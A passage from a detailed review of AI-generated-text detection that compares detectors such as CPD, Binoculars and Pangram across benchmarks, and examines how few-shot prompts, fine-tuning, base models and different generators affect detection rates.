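| haunted | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.10 | −1.36 |

The average gain, weighted by the probabilities in the second column, is 0.26. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, so it measures how much information the earlier words supply at this point. Mutual information is a similar average, with the prompt in place of the earlier words. For each word in the text, CPD subtracts the average gain from the actual word's gain. It then sums these differences over the text and divides by the standard deviation the sum would have if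 the model had drawn the words. A text scores high if its words fit the earlier context better than the model's own choices would on average.

Tang and colleagues tested CPD on three collections of human text and unedited AI text. GEN has eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-OSS and Llama 3 families. DetectRL-X, a 2026 successor to DetectRL, has GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. HART has six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of AI texts that the detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate:

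| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X (English) | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.43, 8.7% | 0.56, 8.7% | 0.76, 15.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.46, 23.8% | 0.68, 9.2% | 0.91, 85.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47, 26.5% | 0.69, 15.7% | 0.91, 84.3% |
| CPD | 0.94, 80.3% | 0.92, 65.6% | 0.98, 93.0% |

Subtracting the average gain accounts for most of CPD's advantage. Without that step, the AUROC was 0.58 on GEN, 0.59 on DetectRL-X and 0.66 on HART. CPD's weak point, like EchoPrompt's, is its stand-in. Replacing Falcon-7B with its post-trained version lowered the AUROC on GEN from 0.94 to 0.80, mainly because human texts then scored higher. CPD also needs a fair amount of text. With only the first 64 tokens of each document, it caught an average of 40% of AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 80% with 256 tokens.

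Binoculars caught only 9% of the AI texts in DetectRL-X, which contains 1,500 English texts by each of its four generators. That figure is an average across the generators, so the rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could differ considerably from it. Binoculars caught 86% of the AI texts in HART, which also includes GPT-4o. The two collections differ in the kind of writing, the prompts and the other generators, and any of these may matter more than the presence of GPT-4o.

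None of these tests compares text from prompts with and without exemplars. CPD is promising for few-shot text because it responds to how words fit together within the text and depends less on the prompt, but strong results on ordinary text do not show that it would work on few-shot text.

### What few-shot prompts did in DetectRL

DetectRL includes few-shot prompts. Wu and colleagues collected human-written paper abstracts, news articles, stories and reviews, and had four models from 2023 write matching texts: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B. The direct prompt for an abstract gives the title and a number of sentences. The few-shot prompt gives almost the same instruction after three other titles with their human-written abstracts. A search program picked these three examples for their similarity to the new title.

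The prompts compared in DetectRL differ mainly in their exemplars. This comparison therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of exemplars than the experiments of Epoch AI, Wang and colleagues, or Xia and colleagues, whose prompts differed in other ways too. However, DetectRL's exemplars come from several authors, so the comparison does not test style imitation.

The table gives the AUROC for text from each prompt. Most of the detectors here used GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small model from 2021, to calculate probabilities.

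| Detector | Direct prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.893 | 0.895 |
| Log-rank | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| LRR | 0.858 | 0.827 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.796 | 0.689 |
| Binoculars | 0.949 | 0.921 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.777 | 0.759 |

The average fell by 1.7 points, but the detectors differed widely. Fast-DetectGPT lost almost 11 points, while log-likelihood did not get worse. If exemplars always made AI text look much less probable to a scorer without the prompt, log-likelihood should have dropped most, since it applies no correction. Either the exemplars in DetectRL added little hidden information, or they also made the models write more predictably and the two effects cancelled out.

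Wu and colleagues also tried a second prompt, borrowed from an existing evasion method, that tells the model to write more like a person. Together, the two prompts lowered the average AUROC by 1.97 points, compared with 15.67 points for paraphrasing. Much of this gap comes from one of the three paraphrasing methods, which brought the average down to 0.30. The other two lowered it by about four points on average. The paper's summary and detailed tables also disagree slightly. Binoculars has an AUROC of 0.935 on the two prompts combined in the summary, but 0.921 and 0.889 in the detailed tables, so a difference of one or two points deserves little weight.

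Bao and colleagues retested DetectRL with Llama 3 8B as the stand-in, again combining the two prompts:

| Detector | Direct prompt | Few-shot and human-style prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.956 | 0.923 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| Binoculars | 0.979 | 0.959 |
| IRM | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| EchoPrompt | 0.996 | 0.981 |

The stand-in again mattered more than the prompt. Changing it raised the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT on direct text from 0.796 to 0.975, and log-likelihood now lost about three points. Bao and colleagues also report separate AUROCs for EchoPrompt, which scored 0.970 on few-shot text and 0.996 on both direct text and text from the human-style prompt. Nearly all of its loss therefore came from the exemplars. Unlike the request to sound human, they may have moved the text away from the usual style of an assistant's reply, which is what EchoPrompt measures.

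DetectRL shows how exemplars affect detection, but not whether they do so by widening the gap in log-probability, because its detectors never received the prompt. Taguchi and colleagues supplied the prompt, but it contained no exemplars. To settle this, researchers could combine the two designs and score the same few-shot text with the full prompt, with only the instruction, and with no prompt. The difference between the first two scores would show how much of the gap comes from the exemplars. Scoring human texts in the same three ways would show how much of that difference is specific to AI writing.

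### Why a small change in AUROC can mean many more misses

A fall of two points in the AUROC sounds negligible, but it can double the number of misses if the false-positive rate has to stay low. Suppose that the scores of human texts follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that those of AI texts follow the same curve with a mean of d. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

share caught at a 1% false-positive rate = Φ(d − 2.33)

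Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and 2.33 is the threshold that 1% of human texts exceed.

| AUROC | d | AI texts caught | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.97 | 2.66 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 50% |

When the AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the detector misses more than twice as many AI texts at the strict threshold. The AUROC barely changes because most AI texts still score above most human texts, but many of them drop below that threshold.

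The results of Bao and colleagues have the same pattern, although real scores do not follow normal curves exactly. EchoPrompt's average AUROC was only 0.7 points higher than IRM's, but at a 1% false-positive rate, EchoPrompt caught 81.9% of AI texts and IRM caught 73.1%, so IRM missed about 50% more. On the few-shot text in DetectRL, Binoculars had a respectable AUROC of 0.921, but at the threshold that Wu and colleagues chose, it missed 25% of the AI texts and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

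The AUROC and the share of AI texts caught can move in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues also tested AI texts from DetectRL-X that a model had expanded. The AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.68 on the originals to 0.78 on the expanded versions, but the share it caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 9.2% to 0.3%. The expansion must have made many AI texts look more machine-written to Binoculars than the typical human text, while leaving almost none above the cutoff that 5% of human texts exceed.

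These shares all depend on a threshold that suits the test texts, but in practice a user has to choose the threshold beforehand on other texts. Tang and colleagues set each detector's threshold on a separate part of GEN so that it would flag at most 5% of human texts. With that threshold, Binoculars flagged 3.8% of the human texts in the GEN test and 30.2% in DetectRL-X. CPD's rate rose less, from 3.8% to 7.0%, but it flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish. A change in the kind of human writing can therefore harm detection more than any few-shot prompt did in DetectRL.

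### Scores by generator

The generator affects detection much more than the prompt did. In DetectRL, the AUROC of Binoculars was 0.97 for Llama 2, 0.93 for PaLM 2, 0.88 for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for Claude Instant. These figures include paraphrased and otherwise altered texts, which lowers all of them, but the mix was the same for every generator. Log-likelihood also did best on Llama 2 and worst on Claude Instant. By contrast, a RoBERTa detector trained on text by each generator had an AUROC above 0.99 for all four.

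GEN has newer generators, with about 250 unedited texts by each. The last two columns give the share caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Generator | Log-likelihood, AUROC | Binoculars, AUROC | Lastde++, AUROC | CPD, AUROC | Binoculars, caught | CPD, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 22% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 41% | 87% |
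| Gemma 3 12B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 2% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 2% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 3% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 4% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 70% | 86% |

A model's developer is a poor predictor of how detectable its text is. OpenAI released both GPT-OSS models, but Binoculars detected 70% of the larger model's texts and 4% of the smaller model's. Text from larger models was not harder to detect. Binoculars did better on the larger model in the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS pairs, and about equally badly on the two Gemma models.

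For GPT-OSS 20B, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.03, a reversal like those Gao and colleagues found on imitations of individual authors. GEN does not test style imitation, so these scores can reverse without personalisation. A wrong assumption about the probability the stand-in assigns to AI text would be enough to cause this. CPD's scores did not reverse for any of the eight generators, but it missed nearly two thirds of GPT-OSS 20B's texts.

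## Prompting, fine-tuning and base models

Trained detectors such as Pangram do not score a text by its word probabilities, so the missing prompt cannot explain why exemplars sometimes help a text evade them. Aerts describes Pangram's task as recognising an author. Assistant models are trained to write clearly and helpfully, and those preferences are then very hard to keep out of their prose. If detectors mainly respond to this assistant style, exemplars should only partly hide it, and further training on human writing should remove much more of it. A base model, which has had no post-training, should also be hard to detect even without exemplars.

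### Twenty excerpts or an author's complete works

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested two ways of getting a model to write like a well-known author. The 50 authors it tried to imitate included Han Kang, Margaret Atwood, Ernest Hemingway and Junot Díaz.

The first way was to give GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a long prompt for each author. The prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage. The model had to write its own version of that passage in up to 450 words. Graduate students of creative writing at leading American universities worked from the same prompt. This produced 150 AI excerpts and 150 human ones, three of each per author.

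The second method was fine-tuning, which the researchers tried for 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original passages, leaving out the passage used in the test. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, prompted with a summary and a short instruction but no samples.

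| Who wrote the excerpts | Number | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing students | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| Models prompted with 20 excerpts | 150 | 97% | 91% |
| Models fine-tuned on the author's books | 30 | 3% | 0% |

A text counted as flagged if its AI score was at least 0.9. Pangram's 3% is a single excerpt out of 30, so its Wilson interval is wide, from about 1% to 17%. GPTZero flagged none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

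The two AI rows also differ in their generators and authors, but this cannot explain the gap. Pangram missed at most five of the 150 prompted excerpts. Even if all five were GPT-4o's imitations of authors from the fine-tuning group, Pangram would still have caught 25 of the 30 prompted excerpts GPT-4o wrote for those authors, whereas it caught one of the 30 by the fine-tuned models.

Chakrabarty and colleagues did not include a zero-shot prompt for comparison. But with 20 samples and a description of the style in the prompt, Pangram still detected about 97% of the excerpts and GPTZero about 91%, so these additions lowered their detection rates by at most about 3 and 9 points. Newer models may gain more from samples, since Epoch AI found miss rates of 10.1% for Pangram and 10.8% for GPTZero with only five samples.

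One pair of excerpts illustrates the difference in prose. The summary covered the end of Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, where the narrator loses her friend Reva in the September 11 attacks and rewatches the news footage. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the long prompt, called one image "a haunting reminder of the fragility of life". The fine-tuned GPT-4o began with a phone call in which Reva says, "I gotta go, weirdo. I'm at the gym."

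Fine-tuned models sometimes make grammatical mistakes, which might have made their text look human. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar, typing errors and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. If the detectors received the corrected versions, as seems likely, mistakes do not explain the low detection rate. The correction may even have restored a little of GPT-4o's usual style.

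### What the expert readers preferred

The writing students also served as expert readers but never judged their own excerpts. They and 516 college-educated general readers saw pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style or, in a separate task, the better-written one. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The percentages for prompted models are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

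| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing students | Closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Writing students | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Experts preferred the human excerpts to the prompted ones by a wide margin, but after fine-tuning they preferred the model's excerpts. General readers did not object even to the prompted excerpts.

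Chakrabarty and colleagues also related the experts' choices to Pangram's scores. Among the pairs with a prompted excerpt, going from a score of 0 to 1 divided the odds that an expert would choose an excerpt for its style by 6.3. AI authorship alone divided the odds by almost the same number, 6.25. Pangram gave most of the human excerpts a score near 0 and most of the prompted ones a score near 1, so its score was in effect a label for authorship. Any other detector that separated the two groups as well would have given much the same result, whatever features it used, so the result doesn't establish that experts disliked the same qualities that Pangram detects.

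Clichés link Pangram's scores to the experts' choices more directly. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers checked the lists. In a statistical analysis, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the relationship between the scores and the choices. Three measured features together accounted for 25.4%, leaving most of the relationship unexplained. For the fine-tuned excerpts, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. However, only one of those excerpts scored above Pangram's cutoff, so the scores varied little.

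### Base and post-trained models continuing the same text

Fine-tuning an assistant on novels adds an author's style and may also remove some of the assistant's, so comparing a base model with its post-trained version isolates the effect of post-training better. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such pairs of open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

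1. They took the first 75 to 100 tokens of 500 human texts, divided equally among scientific abstracts, news articles, college essays, short fiction and opinion pieces.
2. The base and post-trained models each wrote a text with the same opening.
3. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. They also used a language model to screen out garbled text by the base models.
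4. They removed the shared opening and ran the rest through the detectors.

Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Language models wrote all of these continuations, so machine authorship alone was not enough to trigger either detector. Every detector tested except Fast-DetectGPT flagged post-trained text more often than base-model text, and Fast-DetectGPT also had a higher false-positive rate on human text. Intervening on the post-trained models' internal activations lowered detection rates for most of these models, which supports a causal link between post-training and detectability.

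However, the base and post-trained models received different prompts. A base model got the opening as raw text, sometimes after a line such as "The following is a short story." A post-trained model got a chat message asking it to write, for example, a news article on a given topic, beginning with the given words. Anand and colleagues therefore also gave three post-trained models the raw text. Detection was still higher than for the corresponding base models, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. In the main test, Pangram's gap between post-trained and base models was 89 points, averaged over all models. The chat format probably brings out much of the assistant style, particularly for Qwen. Few-shot prompts normally use the same format, which may be one reason exemplars do so little to suppress that style.

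### Overlap with human writing

Anand and colleagues also compared the texts without using a detector. They built a searchable collection of about 3.5 terabytes of public text, nearly all from before 2023, and measured how much of each continuation appeared in it word for word. At every word of a continuation, they looked for the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the collection. The overlap density is the average length of these runs:

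overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

Here N is the number of words, and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the lengths of the runs that start at the first word, the second word and so on. Suppose the collection contains every word of "The kettle sulks on the stove" and the phrases "the kettle" and "on the stove", but not "kettle sulks" or "sulks on". The six runs have lengths of 2, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1, so the density is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the collection contains the whole of "The kettle is on the stove", the runs for that sentence have lengths of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 3.5.

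A second measure, coverage, is the percentage of words that fall within matching runs of at least ten words.

| Genre | Density, human | Density, base | Density, post-trained | Coverage, human | Coverage, base | Coverage, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 64.7% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 67.6% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
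| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 51.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 55.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |

The human figures are high partly because the collection draws on some of the same sources as the test, including the site that supplied the college essays. The difference between base and post-trained models is more informative. In every genre, post-training moved the wording further from existing human text.

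Base models may also pass as human because they copy text from their training data. More than a third of the words in their abstracts belonged to matching runs of ten or more words. Some of these runs will be stock phrases, but others may be memorised passages. A detector that labels a copied passage human is arguably right about who wrote it. But copying is unlikely to explain the whole result, because only 8% of the words in base models' opinion pieces belonged to such runs, and the gap in detection between base and post-trained text was generally large in all five genres.

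### One sentence of human context

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, varied the opening as well as the model. They took the first sentences of 256 human and 256 AI passages from the same kinds of sources, such as news articles and paper abstracts. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, each in a base and a post-trained version, continued each sentence once. Pangram and GPTZero then scored the continuations without the openings. Xu and colleagues describe both detectors as trained neural classifiers, although Epoch AI emphasises perplexity in describing GPTZero.

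The results are average probabilities of human authorship, so they are not directly comparable with the share of texts flagged. These are the figures for Llama 3 8B after human-written openings:

| Detector | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

Post-training lowered the estimated probability that a continuation was human-written by 66 points with GPTZero and 82 with Pangram. The drops were similar for Qwen3 8B and after AI-written openings. Continuations of human-written openings looked only slightly more human than continuations of AI-written ones.

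Xu and colleagues then trained the post-trained models further on educational web pages, using plain next-word prediction. This restored much of the human-likeness the models had lost. The web pages had no particular author to imitate, so a model evidently doesn't need to learn one writer's voice to evade these detectors.

### Assistant style as an explanation

The simplest explanation for these results is that trained detectors respond largely to the style that post-training gives a model. Text from base models passes as human because it lacks this style. Further training on human text can remove much of the style, while examples in a prompt only make some other choices more likely. Imitation can change individual features a lot and even reverse some, as Gao and colleagues found. But Pangram combines a great many features, and enough of the assistant's usual choices normally remain for it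 to detect the text.

Studies of style that did not rely on commercial detectors agree with this. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared human and AI texts on measures of grammar and style, and a base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts best overall. Gupta and Ishihara plotted reviews by six recent models that were imitating individual customers. Each model's reviews formed a separate cluster, so each had kept a recognisable style of its own while imitating many different people. (The type of plot they used distorts distances, which makes the clusters more trustworthy than the gaps between them.)

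The explanation may also account for some of the differences between genres. In the benchmark's comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5, instruction tuning barely shifted informational writing but pushed fiction further towards an extreme. That would fit the idea that there is less for samples to correct in scientific prose than in fiction, although the comparison used an old model and no samples.

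Base and fine-tuned models may also get past detectors because their text is unlike the detectors' training data. Writing the matched AI texts in Pangram's training data calls for a model that follows instructions, so base-model text is probably rare there. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector, DivEye, that was trained on text from eight model variants, one of them a base model. It was 97.33% accurate on new base-model text, the lowest of its eight scores. Base-model text therefore contains usable signs of machine writing, but a detector has to learn them from examples. Detectors' verdicts may depend heavily on the assistant style partly because most of the AI text they train on is written in it.

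### What else fine-tuning changes

The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning does not isolate style. A model trained on all of an author's books also learns the author's characters, settings, favourite subjects and typical scenes. It is also trained on far more text, on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompt contained, according to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). Copying from the books is a less likely explanation, since the researchers checked the excerpts for repeated wording and generated new ones where they found it.

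Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models to imitate 30 authors and found almost no relationship between the amount of training text and readers' preference for the AI excerpts. They trained one model on Tony Tulathimutte's two books and another on 22 by Haruki Murakami. They did not report whether the amount of training text was related to detection.

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) used much less text and did not fine-tune models on individual authors. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama 3 models on 800 or 2,000 human tweets about random topics. Even 2,000 tweets contain no more text than about one novel. The models then wrote tweets about controversial subjects such as Brexit and climate change, and the researchers compared these with human tweets on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 for emojis, for example, would mean that every AI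 tweet had more emojis than every human tweet.

| Feature of GPT-4o's tweets | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the difference between AI and human tweets in most features, although GPT-4o went from using too many hashtags to using too few. A RoBERTa detector was up to 99% accurate on tweets from the original models but did significantly worse on tweets from the fine-tuned ones, even after training on that kind of text. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot explain the drop, so fine-tuning must have made the tweets harder to tell from human ones. In a separate experiment, 250 participants classified 54% of the tweets correctly when the AI ones came from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

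A tweet gives a detector less text to analyze than a 450-word excerpt does. Still, the tweet experiment and Xu and colleagues' training on web pages together make it unlikely that detectors miss fine-tuned text only because the model has learned a particular author's material. A better test would fine-tune GPT-4o on one novelist and have it imitate another. If detectors still missed the output, the loss of the assistant style would be the more likely reason.

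### Opening sentences and exemplars

The small effect of human context in the experiment by Xu and colleagues is weak evidence about few-shot prompting. A single sentence reveals the topic and perhaps the tone, but five complete emails also show how a person opens, closes, jokes and punctuates, and the prompt usually includes an instruction to copy these habits. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, more than half of the emails that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote from such prompts got past GPTZero.

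*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which models continued human texts from longer openings, of 500 words, though it didn't test commercial detectors. The post-trained models still used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people did. They also used more nouns formed from verbs and adjectives. Llama's base models again came closer to human writing. A 500-word opening from one text differs from several texts by one author, but the result shows that an assistant's grammar can persist even after that much human writing.

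Of these tests, the one by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which used 20 excerpts, is the closest to an ordinary few-shot prompt, and Pangram still caught 97% of the results. But its generators date from 2024. To compare the effects of exemplars and post-training directly, researchers would have to test a base model and its post-trained version, each with and without the same exemplars. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not normally release base versions of their latest models, so outsiders could run this test only on open models.

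### Base models in practice

Few people would choose a base model to write a document, because it does not reliably follow instructions and may drift off topic. Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare 50 sets of continuations. It chose the post-trained version over the base one 94% of the time for fluency and 97% of the time for relevance, with ties counted as half. Only the post-trained models had received topic descriptions, which may explain some of the difference in relevance but not in fluency. A detector that fails on base models will therefore miss little of the AI text that teachers or editors receive.

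Fine-tuned assistants are a more practical way to evade detectors because they still follow instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words at $81 per author. Dawkins and colleagues paid between 3 cents and $26 for each model they fine-tuned to write tweets, and training took between ten minutes and three hours. Pasting a few writing samples into a chat window is even easier, but it leaves more of the assistant's style in the text.

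## Fifteen models as writers and as judges

Post-trained assistants also differ in how easy their text is to detect. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, published in September 2026, Haiyue Yuan and colleagues gave fifteen of them the same prompts and had each one judge the texts of all fifteen. The prompts contained no exemplars, so the results show how the models differ in zero-shot writing.

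### A thousand prompts for fifteen models

Yuan and colleagues reused 1,000 human texts and 1,000 prompts from a smaller study, *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Ji and colleagues had designed the prompts to fit the themes, structure and style of the human texts. For example, one prompt calls for 150 to 300 words on how temperature, pressure and volume affect a gas. Every model also received a fixed instruction to write continuous prose without headings or lists.

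| Generation | Models |
|---|---|
| First (2023 to early 2024) | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Mixtral 8×22B |
| Second (2024–25) | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4 32B |
| Third (2026) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6 Max, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro |

Each model wrote one text per prompt, which gave 15,000 AI texts. Each model then judged all of these and the 1,000 human texts, answering "human" or "machine" with an explanation. Of the 240,000 verdicts, 233,428 were valid, and the researchers left out the rest, which were missing or unreadable.

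The human texts come from the public benchmark described in *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024). Its English part consists of student essays, Wikipedia and WikiHow articles, Reddit answers, paper abstracts and peer reviews. *M4GT-Bench* warns that leftovers from web pages and PDF files, such as stray line breaks, can give human texts away. At least one judge used such clues. GPT-5.5 correctly called one text human because it took missing material for an extraction error.

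The topics may not match closely either. Among the examples in Yuan and colleagues' paper, a human-written history of Brentford Football Club and a prompt for a conversation about academic pressure are both numbered 43. Both problems could make human texts easier to recognise and so inflate the judges' accuracy. They matter less for comparing generators, because every generator's texts were set against the same 1,000 human texts.

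### How to read the grid

The main result is a grid with 15 rows and 15 columns. Each row is a generator, each column is a judge, and each cell gives the judge's accuracy on that generator's 1,000 texts together with the 1,000 human ones. A judge that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Here are five of the rows and six of the columns, with the average over all fifteen judges:

| Generator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | All 15 judges |
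|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 73.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 47.4 | 76.8 | 70.8 | 96.9 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.1 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 98.8 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4 | 63.9 | 53.8 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 72.8 |

The texts in the GPT-4o row were nearly impossible or very easy to detect, depending on the judge. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than chance, GPT-4o was right about three times in four, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost no mistakes. The Llama 3.3 row had the same pattern with slightly higher numbers. In the Gemini 3.1 row, the three newest judges still did well, but Gemini's accuracy dropped to 94.2%.

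As in Xia and colleagues' grid, the human texts stay the same whichever model wrote the AI texts, so a small difference in a judge's accuracy reflects a larger difference in the share of AI texts it missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy as a judge was 5.7 points lower on its own texts than on Llama's, so it missed about 11 more of every 100 AI texts.

The choice of judge affected accuracy far more than the choice of generator. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 48.0% for GPT-3.5 to 99.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a spread of 51 points. Averaged over the judges, accuracy varied by only 7 points across generators, from 72.8% on text by Claude Opus 4.7 to 80.0% on text by Llama 3.3.

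### Which generators were hardest to detect

An average over all fifteen judges gives GPT-3.5's verdicts as much weight as GPT-5.5's, although nobody who wanted reliable verdicts would now use GPT-3.5. Five judges had an average accuracy above 96%: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6 Max and Claude Opus 4.7. The next best reached 84.8%. Averaging only the five strongest judges' results gives a different ranking:

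| Generator | Accuracy, all 15 judges | Accuracy, five strongest judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.3 | 98.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 79.2 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2 | 98.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.9 | 97.8 |
| GLM-4 32B | 76.8 | 98.7 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 76.6 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 76.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.8 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 98.4 |
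| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.5 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74.5 | 97.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 74.5 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.8 | 98.1 |

Llama 3.3 is still the easiest to detect, but its lead over several other models is now less than a tenth of a point, too small to be meaningful. Claude Opus 4.7 moves from hardest to fifth hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro becomes the hardest, partly because it was unusually bad at judging its own texts. Without Gemini among the judges, its texts and Kimi K2.6's are almost equally hard to detect.

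Claude's texts were the hardest to detect on average across all the judges because the weaker judges did so badly on them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was right only 40.9% of the time on the test with Claude's texts. It labelled about 45% of the human texts as AI but only 27% of Claude's.

With only the five strongest judges, seven of the eight models from 2026 are still harder to detect than every older model, and the eighth, Qwen3.6 Max, is level with the older models. The effect is modest. The five judges missed about 6 percentage points more of Gemini's texts than of Llama's, and the difference between Claude and Llama was 1 to 2 points.

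The prompts in the grid included no samples of human writing, and the models might rank differently if they did. A generator whose usual style is easy to detect might be good at imitation, or the reverse. In Epoch AI's test, which did include samples, the hardest generator to detect depended on the detector. Repeating the grid with a few samples added to each of the same 1,000 prompts would show whether the ranking changes.

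### How old and new judges go wrong

Accuracy combines two kinds of error, and the three generations of judges differ in which kind they make. This table gives their average error rates:

| Judges | First-generation texts missed | Second-generation texts missed | Third-generation texts missed | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| Second generation | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
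| Third generation | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The oldest judges labeled most texts human, whether a person or a model wrote them. The second generation caught more than half of the AI texts but also labeled more than a third of the human texts as AI. The third generation made far fewer mistakes of both kinds, although it missed about twice as many texts by its own generation as by the earlier ones.

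These averages hide large differences between judges. The grid also reports each judge's F1, a score that combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of AI verdicts that were correct. For equal numbers of human and AI texts, accuracy (A) and F1 together determine both error rates:

share of AI texts caught = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

false-positive rate = share of AI texts caught + 1 − 2A

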